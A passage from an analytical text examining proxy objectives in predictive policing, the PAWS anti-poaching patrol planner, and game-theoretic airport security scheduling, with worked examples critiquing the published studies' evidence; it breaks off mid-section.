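Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the feedback loop to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two districts, and an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The model assumes that the police are unbiased and that patrols discover crime at each district's true rate.

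If the two rates are equal, the split of patrols settles at a value that depends on chance and on the starting balls, and it need not be even. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the share of patrols sent to B eventually approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues consider a result good if patrols are in proportion to crime, which would give B 11 ÷ 21, or 52.4%.

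A simplified version shows why. Suppose a police force makes 1,000 patrols in each round and divides them according to the previous round's discoveries, starting from an equal split. Leaving out chance, the numbers are:

| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45.2 | 60.2 |
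| 6 | 383 | 617 | 38.3 | 67.9 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 27.8 | 79.4 |
| 21 | 129 | 871 | 12.9 | 95.8 |
| 31 | 54 | 946 | 5.4 | 104.0 |

The patrol split in round 2 is exactly right. After that, the force finds more crime in B both because B has more crime and because B has more patrols, but it attributes the whole difference to B's higher crime rate. If b is B's share of patrols, its share in the next round is 0.11b ÷ (0.11b + 0.10(1 − b)), so the ratio of B's patrols to the other area's grows by 10% each round.

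This version exaggerates the speed because the force uses only the last round's data. The original urn keeps every ball. If it started with ten of each colour, then, ignoring chance variation, it would still be sending only about 61% of patrols to B after some 2,600 discoveries. Real software falls somewhere between the two. Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn that gradually loses old balls, using the drug-use estimates for the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. The busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose to 100%. In 300 simulations of PredPol itself, each covering a year, the shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right value.

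Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come from both districts wherever the officer is. If reports and discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the example above, close to the correct 52.4%. With rates of 10% and 20%, B gets 73.2% when it should get 66.7%, which is a larger error. This second error matters more because forecasts are most useful when districts differ.

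The proposed correction discards some discoveries before they reach the software. Each discovery stays in the data with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the *other* district. In round 11 of the table, the force would keep 27.8% of the 79.4 crimes found in B (22.1) and 72.2% of the 27.8 found in A (20.1). B then accounts for 52.4% of the remaining discoveries, which is the correct share. The method needs no access to the software's internal workings. In the PredPol simulations, it brought the shares back to around the correct values, though they still fluctuated.

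The correction assumes that discoveries per patrol and residents' reports follow the true crime rate. If officers in A search more people and so record twice as much crime per visit, the filtered data will still overstate crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might then fail. The correction also requires every district to receive some patrols. A program that lists only the top squares could leave one district with none, and the filter would then discard every discovery made in the other.

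### The Los Angeles trials

PredPol's developers could answer that their software forecasts crimes that victims report, and that they tested it in the field. Between November 2011 and January 2013, Mohler and colleagues ran trials in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, targeting burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Each day the algorithm and a crime analyst separately chose 20 map squares per shift, and officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing that there were two kinds. Over 510 test days, counting each division separately, the algorithm's squares contained 4.2% of the target crimes, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' squares. The squares covered at most 1.3% of a division.

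The patrols' effect on crime is less certain. Mohler and colleagues compared each day's crime count with the minutes that officers spent in the squares. On algorithm days, each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes (standard error 0.43). At average patrol levels, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58, a reduction of 7.4%. On analyst days, the estimate was 0.47 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes (standard error 0.51), which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error of about 0.67. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, accept that the data are not precise enough to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

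The random draw determined which map officers carried but not how long they patrolled. Officers visited the squares when they had time to spare, and they probably had more of it on days with little crime, so low crime may have caused some of the extra patrolling. Comparing algorithm days with analyst days directly avoids this problem, and the totals were close. Foothill division recorded 346 target crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 and 8.9 a day, respectively. These counts are too small to rule out a benefit of a few per cent.

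According to the study's own disclosure, two of its authors co-founded PredPol and three more sat on its board of advisers, so other evaluations deserve extra weight. Their results are mixed. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied prediction boxes in another large jurisdiction and found that the additional police presence reduced serious property crime but had racially disproportionate effects on arrests. The RAND Corporation's evaluation of a different system in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in crime, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*.

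Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles trials to test whether the algorithm changed who was arrested. Across whole divisions, the racial mix of arrests was about the same on algorithm days and analyst days, and total arrests were not significantly higher on algorithm days. Inside the squares, arrests roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days, after adjusting for unequal numbers of days. Recorded crime there rose at least as much in two divisions and almost as much in the third, so arrests per crime did not increase significantly in any division. The racial mix inside the squares did not change significantly, but that test included few arrests. In Southwest division, arrests of Black people in the squares rose from 71 to 158 and of Latino people from 25 to 44, while arrests of white people stayed at 6.

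These results show no sign that the algorithm was more biased than the analysts, but they do not show that either was fair, because an algorithm that reproduced an existing bias would pass the same test. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest.

The trials also did little to test the feedback loop. Patrolling a street does not generate many new burglary reports, but it can easily generate drug arrests. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if the data change to arrests or to offences that police pursue at their discretion. On this point, they are closer to Lum and Isaac than the papers' titles suggest. Each trial lasted less than eight months, and the analysts' maps repeatedly replaced the algorithm's, so a slow loop would have had little chance to develop.

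Victims' reports are also biased. According to official US figures cited by The Markup, Black, Latino and lower-income victims are more likely to report a crime than white and higher-income ones. A model trained on reports could therefore overstate the difference in crime between neighbourhoods even without a runaway feedback loop.

### Audits of the software in use

In 2021 The Markup obtained PredPol's predictions for 38 US jurisdictions from an unsecured server. The predictions disproportionately directed officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. This disparity alone does not prove an error, since nobody knows the true distribution of crime in those places.

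The accuracy of the predictions is hard to check because a patrol that prevents a crime makes a correct forecast look wrong. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) avoided this problem by using data from Plainfield, New Jersey, where the police had bought the software but hardly used it. Officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations in about ten months of 2018. The Markup removed those 129 and checked whether a crime of the predicted type occurred at each remaining location during the shift the prediction covered.

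| Predicted crime | Predictions | Share that matched a crime | Reported crimes that a prediction matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 34 of 336 |

The Markup emphasized the software's success rate of under 0.5%, but the low base rate of crime explains much of that figure. The software made 80 predictions a day in a town with about one relevant crime a day, so even if every crime had fallen in one box, only 1.4% of the predictions would have been right. The share of crimes predicted, 10%, is more informative. The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but did not calculate how many crimes randomly placed boxes would have contained. Mohler and colleagues calculated that random boxes in Southwest division would have contained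 1.0% of crimes, while the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% on days when officers did not use its map.

An accurate forecast may be of little use if officers already know where crime is concentrated. Elgin, Illinois, has also dropped the software, and its police chief wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. A Plainfield captain told The Markup that the department dropped the product because it rarely, if ever, used it.

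### Withdrawals and legal limits

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-planning product called Resource Router. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code. It had already acquired HunchLab, another predictive policing company, in 2018, so Geolitica's closure did not end the business of directing patrols by software.

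Other systems make predictions about people. Lum and Isaac describe a "heat list" of about 400 people whom Chicago police expected to be involved in violent crime, including a 22-year-old man with no violent record. The approach is still in use. In September 2026 Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity to choose drivers for local police to stop.

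The European Union's AI Act restricts predictions about people far more than predictions about places. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits assessing the risk that an individual will commit a crime solely on the basis of profiling or personality. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the article does not ban crime forecasting in general. The prohibition took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Forum knew of no announced enforcement action.

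The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban but are not binding. According to the law firm Freshfields, they exclude from the ban predictions about the likelihood of crime in an area, unless the system uses location data to profile a person. A program that ranks city blocks by past drug arrests would therefore normally fall outside the ban, even if patrols it directed had led to most of those arrests.

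## Anti-poaching patrols planned from incomplete records

Rangers in a wildlife park learn about poaching mainly from what they find on patrol, mostly wire snares hidden in vegetation, unlike police, who also hear from victims in places they don't patrol. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), developed in Milind Tambe's laboratory at Harvard University, uses the rangers' finds to predict where they should go next. Park managers want animals to survive, but the proxy objective of PAWS is to detect poaching in as many places as possible. It has to estimate where poaching can be detected from incomplete records.

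### Three parks and their records

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-stage version of PAWS. The first stage predicts the risk of poaching in each part of a park, and the second plans patrol routes. The data came from two national parks in Uganda and a wildlife sanctuary in Cambodia, where rangers log their patrols in SMART (Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool). Each record covers one 1 km by 1 km cell over three months, or two months in the dry-season set.

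| Park | Cells | Records over six years | Records with poaching | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Uganda | 4,613 | 18,254 | 2,602 | 14.3% |
| Queen Elizabeth, Uganda | 2,522 | 19,864 | 937 | 4.7% |
| Srepok, Cambodia | 3,750 | 43,269 | 155 | 0.36% |
| Srepok, dry season only | 3,750 | 30,569 | 76 | 0.25% |

A record has a positive label if rangers found snares, cartridges, killed animals or other signs of poaching, and a negative label otherwise. Each cell has 19 to 22 features, such as its slope, its animal density and its distance from rivers, roads, villages and patrol posts. The model also uses the distance rangers travelled in the cell during the previous period, because earlier patrols may have scared poachers away.

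If rangers had covered all 4,613 cells of Murchison Falls in every three-month period for six years, there would be about 110,000 records. There are about a sixth as many. Srepok has more records but fewer finds, and its records without finds are probably less reliable because its 72 rangers travel by motorbike and have less chance to look closely at the ground. The low share of positive labels there could mean less poaching, less detection or both.

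### What an empty record is worth

A snare in a ranger's hand proves that someone was poaching in that cell, however short the patrol. An empty record proves much less. Suppose poachers have set snares in 20% of cells, and that rangers who visit such a cell find them 10% of the time on a brief visit and 70% of the time on a thorough one. If d is the chance of detection, the probability that a cell has snares although the rangers found none is

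0.2 × (1 − d) ÷ (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8).

If rangers find no signs of poaching, the estimated probability that poaching occurred in the cell falls from 20% to 18.4% after the brief visit and to 7.0% after the thorough one. Both visits enter the training set as "no poaching". Such errors are called one-sided label noise because only the negative labels can be wrong. An algorithm that treats all labels as equally reliable will tend to rate a cell as safe because rangers rarely searched it.

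In all three parks, the share of positive records rises with patrol effort, which Xu and colleagues measure in kilometres travelled per cell. Better detection would produce this pattern, but so would rangers' habit of spending more time where they expect poachers.

Modelling imperfect detection does not guarantee better predictions. An early system, CAPTURE, treated poaching as a hidden state that rangers detect imperfectly. A later system, INTERCEPT, used decision trees and ignored imperfect detection, yet it ran faster and predicted better than CAPTURE. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes CAPTURE's weaker performance to its complexity, which made it brittle in practice.

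### Discarding the weakest negatives

PAWS uses a simpler remedy called iWare-E, which trains several classifiers on increasingly strict selections of the data:

1. Choose a series of patrol-effort thresholds. Xu and colleagues set them at percentiles of effort, with 20 classifiers for each Ugandan park and 10 for Srepok.
2. For each threshold, discard the negative records from cells where rangers made no more than that much effort. Keep every positive record.
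3. Train one classifier on each of the resulting sets.
4. Combine their predictions, using the weights that give the smallest error on held-back parts of the training data.

The team trained each model on three years of records, tested it on the fourth, and measured its performance by AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for intrusion detectors. Here, AUC is how often the model gives a higher score to a cell where rangers found poaching than to one where they found none. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

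iWare-E raised AUC by an average of 0.100 across three kinds of classifier and the four datasets. Average gains for individual combinations ranged from 0.027 to 0.171. With Gaussian processes, which PAWS later uses for planning, AUC rose from 0.633 to 0.697 in Murchison Falls and from 0.626 to 0.757 in the Srepok dry season.

These are real improvements at predicting what rangers will find, but they are weaker evidence about where poachers go, because the test year has the same one-sided noise as the training years. If a model correctly predicts snares in a cell where rangers missed them, the test counts the prediction as an error. The filter can also introduce error. In an area that rangers only ever cross quickly, the strictest training sets include any snares they found but leave out the visits when they found none, so a classifier could overestimate the risk there.

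### A penalty for uncertainty

A Gaussian process estimates a cell's risk from similar cells in the training data, and calculates a variance that tends to be large where similar cells are few. In Murchison Falls, the variance was highest in the south-east, where rangers had seldom gone. That area has few large mammals and no patrol posts. Xu and colleagues also estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among decision trees. In their Murchison Falls test, this disagreement had a correlation of 0.979 with the predicted risk, so it added almost no information. The Gaussian process's variance had a correlation of −0.198 with predicted risk.

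The planner combines the two numbers into a utility for spending effort c in a cell:

U(c) = g(c) − β g(c) v(c)

Here g(c) is the predicted probability that poachers strike the cell and rangers detect it, v(c) is the variance rescaled to between 0 and 1, and β, also between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The planner searches for routes that start and end at a patrol post and have the highest total utility for the effort available.

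Suppose rangers have time to patrol only one of two cells. They know cell A well, and its predicted chance of a find is 0.30, with an uncertainty of 0.1. They have seldom visited cell B, where the predicted chance is 0.40, with an uncertainty of 0.6.

| β | Utility of A | Utility of B | Patrol goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.400 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.293 | 0.340 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.285 | 0.280 | A |
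| 1 | 0.270 | 0.160 | A |

The patrol switches from B to A when β passes about 0.48. Nothing about the poachers or the animals has changed, so β reflects an attitude to risk. Xu and colleagues justify the penalty by rangers' incentives, since rangers prefer patrols that are more certain to find snares. The penalty also has a statistical justification, because a planner that always picks the highest predictions will often pick ones that are too high by chance, especially where data are scarce. But if the predictions are right on average even after that selection, the penalty can only reduce the expected number of finds.

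### The 30% improvement

Xu and colleagues report that accounting for uncertainty increased the detection of snares by an average of 30%. No rangers took part in this comparison. The team made one plan with the uncertainty penalty and one without, then scored both using the utility that includes the penalty. Because the first plan was designed to maximise that score, it would always score at least as high as the second, apart from approximation errors.

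The two-cell example shows how misleading the result can be. With β at 1, the cautious plan sends patrols to A and scores 0.270, while the plan without the penalty sends them to B and scores 0.160. By the published measure, the cautious plan is 69% better, but the model predicts that it will produce 25% fewer finds (30 per 100 patrols rather than 40). By the model's predictions, no plan can have more expected detections than the β = 0 plan.

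The ratio is still useful, as Xu and colleagues point out. If it is close to 1, uncertainty hardly affects the plan's value, and collecting more data would gain little. A high ratio means the plan depends heavily on places where the model's predictions are uncertain. To test whether the penalty helps rangers find more snares, researchers would have to send out patrols under both plans and compare how many snares they find.

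### Risk aversion and exploration

A patrol plan that avoids uncertain cells, even those with a high predicted risk, brings back no data from them, so they stay uncertain and the next plan avoids them too. Predictive policing has a related feedback loop, in which finding crime in an area attracts more patrols to it. Xu and colleagues suggested that managers could use the uncertainty map to send patrols where data are lacking.

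Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, developed this idea into an algorithm called LIZARD. It belongs to a family of methods known as bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options repeatedly, and it gives uncertain cells a bonus where PAWS gives them a penalty. In its simplest form, the score of a cell at a given level of effort is

average finds per visit + √(3 ln t ÷ 2n),

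where t is the number of rounds so far and n the number of visits to that cell. After 60 rounds, a cell with 15 finds in 50 visits scores 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. A cell with one find in 10 visits scores 0.10 + 0.78 = 0.88, so the next patrol goes there. If further visits find nothing, its bonus shrinks and patrols move elsewhere.

On its own, this rule would waste a lot of patrol time in areas with little poaching. LIZARD therefore also assumes that cells with similar terrain have similar risks, so a visit to one lowers the uncertainty about others. It uses old records for its averages but counts only new visits when it calculates the bonus. Rangers have usually favoured the cells with the most poaching, so counting old visits would give the neglected cells much larger bonuses and repeatedly send patrols to places with little to find.

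In 500-round simulations (about a year and a half) based on Srepok data, LIZARD closed between 71% and 93% of the gap between a fixed plan based on two months of records and the best possible plan. Another exploring algorithm, MINION, did worse than the fixed plan in all of these settings, so exploration does not always improve on a fixed plan. The simulated poachers did not react to patrols, and the simulator's detection rates came from a classifier trained on Srepok's incomplete records.

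The team had first planned patrols only to gather information. Conservation experts told them that rangers could not spare patrols for this, because every patrol has to prevent poaching now. A single β cannot represent both of the experts' goals, finding snares today and knowing the park better next year.

A system without machine learning handles neglected areas more directly. *Catching needles in haystacks* (Pickles, 2026) describes patrols in 1,200 square kilometres of Malaysian forest, where planners track how long it has been since rangers last patrolled each priority route. After this tracking began, the detection rate for active poaching incursions rose from 16% to 50% with the same number of teams. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the planners introduced a new network of routes at the same time, so it does not isolate the effect of returning to neglected routes.

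### What the field tests measured

Xu, Gholami and colleagues tested the predictions, though not the route planner, in two parks. They chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled, so that the predictions could not succeed just by reflecting past patrol habits, and grouped them by high, medium and low predicted risk. The rangers did not know which group each area belonged to. The areas measured 2 km by 2 km in Murchison Falls and 3 km by 3 km in Srepok, where the team chose five from each risk group that met the park manager's conditions, such as road access.

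The table shows how many of the patrolled cells had signs of poaching.

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 (0%) |
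| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | None |

The order is as predicted in all four trials, and Xu, Gholami and colleagues found the differences statistically significant in both parks. But the Murchison Falls result is hard to interpret because rangers there covered about 5.0 km per high-risk cell, compared with 2.1 km per medium-risk cell and 2.5 km per low-risk cell, and more effort means more detection. Per 100 km, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk cells, 10.4 medium-risk cells and 5.2 low-risk cells. This rate is biased against high-risk cells, because a cell counts only once however long rangers search it. The team took the extra effort as a sign that the rangers' intuition agreed with the model. If so, it is unclear how much the model added to what the rangers already knew.

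Srepok provides better evidence. In the first trial, rangers put similar effort into all three groups, at 2.3 to 2.8 km per cell, and found nothing in the low-risk cells. The main weakness is that the cells came from only five blocks per group. Neighbouring cells tend to resemble each other, so the 42 high-risk cells provide less evidence than 42 scattered ones would.

The paper's summary highlights two totals. Rangers found poaching in 38 cells in Murchison Falls, counting all three risk groups over five months. At Srepok, they removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the two or three hundred that rangers there said was usual. No comparable group of rangers worked without the predictions that month. The number of rangers had also more than doubled since 2016, and snares may have built up over a long time in rarely patrolled areas. Rangers detected poaching in 32 cells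 that month, but the test blocks had only 19 such cells in two months, so some of the snares apparently came from outside the blocks. Xu, Gholami and colleagues had themselves criticised an earlier trial in Queen Elizabeth for comparing finds with historical averages.

### From finding snares to protecting animals

The trials show that PAWS can rank areas by how likely rangers are to find poaching, but they did not measure whether fewer animals died. A high snare count could mean better patrols or more poachers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that rangers remove only 10% of snares, so much of the benefit of patrols may come from deterring poachers, which a count of what rangers find does not measure.

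To look for this effect, the team analysed seven years of patrols in Queen Elizabeth. When a cell was patrolled more in one period, poaching was less likely to be detected there in the next. This held for all five combinations of periods they used. Detection was more likely when neighbouring cells had been patrolled more, which suggests that poachers moved next door. Other explanations are possible, such as a wave of poaching that draws patrols to one cell and then spreads to the next. If displacement is real, though, a plan can look successful in the cells it targets while moving much of the harm elsewhere.

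The team's planning algorithm, MIRROR, instead maximises the amount of wildlife left at the end of the planning period. It also treats risk differently from PAWS. Suppose plan P would leave 90 animals if poachers are easily deterred and 40 if they are not, while plan Q would leave 60 and 45. Someone planning only for the worst case would pick Q, which leaves at least 45 animals, compared with 40 under P. MIRROR compares plans by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the situation that turns out to be true. It picks P because P's greatest possible regret is 5 animals, while Q's is 30. In simulations MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret of the methods tested, but its model of how poaching affects wildlife has not been tested in the field.

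### Diffusion models and robust plans

Two studies from 2025 forecast poaching with generative models, the kind of AI that produces images. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into plausible patterns of poaching across a group of cells. Its forecasts for Murchison Falls had a mean squared error of 23.46, only slightly better than linear regression's 24.40.

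The larger gain came from planning. DiffOracle, the planning system, assumes that the true pattern of poaching may differ from the forecast by up to a set amount, and chooses the randomised patrol plan that does best in the worst such case. Compared with planning that treated the forecast as exact, this reduced average regret by 62% to 74% and worst-case regret by 59% to 79% on synthetic and real data. However, the real data use the number of detected incidents as the measure of poaching. The margin for error therefore applies to a forecast of detections, and may be too small to cover poaching that rangers consistently miss.

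WildFlow, the system in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, addresses this problem by modelling poaching and its detection separately. For a cell where patrols found nothing, it adds the probability that there was no poaching to the probability that there was some but every visit missed it. Kong and colleagues scored WildFlow by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and is higher for better forecasts.

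| Method, Murchison Falls | Average score, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|
| WildFlow | 0.411 |
| Best rival, a graph neural network | 0.384 |
| Logistic regression with a detection model | 0.367 |
| WildFlow without its detection model | 0.297 |

The older, simpler method with a detection model outperformed the new method without one. This is partly because the detection model uses the distance rangers covered in the month being forecast, which helps predict what they will find whether or not it is informative about poachers. WildFlow outperformed the best competing method by 7.0% in Murchison Falls and 10.2% in Queen Elizabeth. Kong and colleagues planned blinded trials in Murchison Falls and in Cross River National Park, Nigeria, in which patrol effort would be similar in each risk group and snares would be counted per kilometre. That design would remove the main ambiguity in the earlier Murchison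 Falls test.

### How far PAWS has spread

In 2019 the developers of PAWS hoped to bring it to more than 800 protected areas by building it into SMART. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported that the next version of SMART would include the risk maps, but that the route planner was not ready. Exact routes were unrealistic because rangers followed clues such as trampled grass and seldom kept to a single path. SMART later offered a beta version of PAWS. On a visit to a reserve in Belize, the PAWS developers encountered illegal logging and hunting with guns, whereas earlier trials had mostly involved snares.

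The SMART record-keeping software is now used at 1,200 sites, according to Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many sites use PAWS. SMART is merging with a rival, EarthRanger, into a product called SERCA, and will eventually stop being a separate program. *The tech inside Uganda’s militarised conservation state* (Oluka, Schramski and Ngwenya, 2026) reports that Uganda's wildlife authority already calls EarthRanger its main tool and has installed it in both Ugandan parks that supplied PAWS with data.

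Their investigation also describes a harm that the PAWS utility leaves out. Residents near Murchison Falls accuse rangers of brutality, and a 20-year-old herder alleges that rangers arrested him on his family's land and beat him. These complaints are about rangers and surveillance in general, not PAWS. But a planner that scores only detections gives no weight to the people whom extra patrols may stop by mistake.

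## Patrol schedules that assume the wrong attacker

PAWS uses thousands of records of past patrols to learn where to send rangers. An airport has very few past attacks to learn from, so the software that schedules its patrols relies on an assumption about how an attacker would choose a target. The software's proxy objective is to limit the harm from this modeled attacker, but the airport's owners want to limit the harm from whoever actually attacks.

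### A scheduler for Los Angeles airport

Police can't guard every part of an airport at all times, and adversaries can watch patrols and exploit any pattern, as Pita, Jain and colleagues point out in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. Their program, ARMOR, randomizes the schedule. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using it in August 2007 for vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. Officers can override the schedule when they need to, according to the team's 2009 paper, *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*.

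ARMOR solves a Stackelberg security game, which has two moves. The defender first commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker observes these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and picks one target. Let xᵢ be the probability that target i has a guard, and qᵢ(x) the probability that the attacker picks it when the coverage is x. The defender receives gᵢ if the attacker meets a guard there and hᵢ, usually a negative number, if the attack succeeds. The defender's expected utility is

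Σ qᵢ(x) × [xᵢgᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)hᵢ].

The police control x, but q has to come from a model of the attacker. ARMOR and similar systems assumed an attacker who always picks the target with the highest expected payoff,

Aᵢ = (1 − xᵢ)rᵢ + xᵢsᵢ,

where rᵢ is the reward for a successful attack and sᵢ the (negative) penalty for capture. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, call this a reasonable starting point for the first systems. They warn that the resulting schedule may fail against attackers who decide in some other way.

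### Models of an imperfect attacker

Quantal response assumes that people usually choose good options but make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of an attack on target i is

qᵢ = e^(λAᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(λAⱼ).

If λ is 0, the attacker picks at random. As λ grows, the attacker approaches perfect rationality.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) kept this formula but replaced the expected payoff Aᵢ with a weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty, w₁xᵢ + w₂rᵢ + w₃sᵢ. This model, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), never multiplies a payoff by its probability, so it may suit people who rely on simple rules of thumb. The weights estimated from the choices of 33 people in ten games were w₁ = −9.85, w₂ = 0.37 and w₃ = 0.15.

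Prospect theory, which comes from psychology, assumes that people judge both payoffs and probabilities in a distorted way. The attacker picks the target with the highest "prospect",

π(1 − xᵢ)V(rᵢ) + π(xᵢ)V(sᵢ).

The value function V turns a gain of c into c^0.88 and a loss of c into −2.25 × c^0.88, so a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weighting function is π(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). At a typical γ of 0.64, a 10% chance is weighted as 18% and a 90% chance as 74%.

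These models can make completely different predictions about a simple choice. Suppose an attacker can try one of two gates and loses 3 points if caught at either. Gate A is worth 8 points and is guarded 59% of the time. Gate B is worth 2 points and is guarded 10% of the time. The expected payoffs are almost equal, at 1.51 and 1.50 points.

| Model of the attacker | Attacks on A | Attacks on B |
|---|---|---|
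| Perfect rationality | 100% | 0% |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 50% | 50% |
| SUQR, with the weights above | 7% | 93% |
| Prospect theory | 0% | 100% |

### Experiments with human attackers

Yang and colleagues tested the models with an online game based on the Los Angeles airport, which has eight terminals. In the game, three guards protected eight gates. Players saw the chance of a guard at each gate and the payoffs for both sides, then chose a gate to attack. Each point was worth one cent. The team used seven sets of payoffs and ten defence plans for each, and at least 80 people played each combination.

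Perfect rationality predicts an attack on the gate with the highest expected payoff, but on average 67% of players attacked a different gate. Prospect theory did slightly worse, predicting the wrong gate for 71%. Quantal response was wrong as often as perfect rationality, because the same gate is the most likely target under both models, but it better predicted how the other attacks would spread. On a measure of distance between the predicted and actual distributions, where 0 is a perfect match, quantal response scored 0.22 or 0.23, depending on λ, and perfect rationality scored 0.76.

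The defence plans based on quantal response scored significantly higher than the perfect-rationality plan in six of the seven sets of payoffs. In five of the seven, they also scored significantly higher than COBRA, an earlier method from Pita's team that allows for limited errors by the attacker. In one game, COBRA left a gate unguarded because an attacker gained only 1 point from a successful attack there. About 10% of players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time.

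*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, presents MATCH, an algorithm that does not try to model human decisions. If the attacker strays from their best target, MATCH limits the defender's extra loss to a set multiple of what the attacker gives up. Nguyen and colleagues report that MATCH beat quantal response across more than 100 sets of payoffs, even though the researchers had tuned quantal response's λ on plenty of data and had not tuned MATCH at all.

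This result raised the question of whether modelling the attacker was worthwhile. Nguyen and colleagues answered it with SUQR, in experiments in which 547 people played 11,102 games. SUQR's predicted distribution of attacks was statistically consistent with players' choices in 51% of 100 test games, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. The team then compared SUQR plans with MATCH plans on 22 sets of payoffs, counting only statistically significant differences.

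| Players and game | SUQR better | MATCH better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 1 | 10 |

The experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They were closer to perfect rationality than the online workers (estimated λ of 0.91 versus 0.77), but the SUQR plan still earned more than the perfect-rationality plan in all 22 games, and the difference was significant in 19. When the team gave MATCH the SUQR formula and tuned it, SUQR's lead in the first row shrank to five wins against three. Much of the original advantage therefore came from a better description of how people choose, which a robust method can also use.

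These experiments are good evidence that people do not maximise expected payoff, even in a simple game with all the numbers on the screen. They are weaker evidence about terrorists, who would have to estimate those numbers and would risk far more than the few cents at stake in the game. Nguyen and colleagues also selected games in which the competing plans differed, so their counts overstate how often the choice of model matters.

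Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) note in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* that there is still no consensus on which model fits people best. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, a study of opportunistic theft, found that adding elements of prospect theory to SUQR improved its predictions, but that people distorted probabilities differently from how prospect theory describes. Attackers also differ from one another. In *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem*, Galinkin, Carter and Mancoridis (2021) calculated when an attacker would choose ransomware over a harder-to-detect keylogger. In their example, a risk-averse attacker would choose ransomware only if it paid more than 64 times as much, while a risk-seeking one would need about 16 times as much.

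### Why an accurate model can give a poor defence

Whichever model they choose, engineers usually fit it to past attacks by minimising prediction error, then compute the best coverage against the fitted model. The fitting step treats all errors of the same size as equally bad, although some matter far more to the defender. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an example of three targets and one guard.

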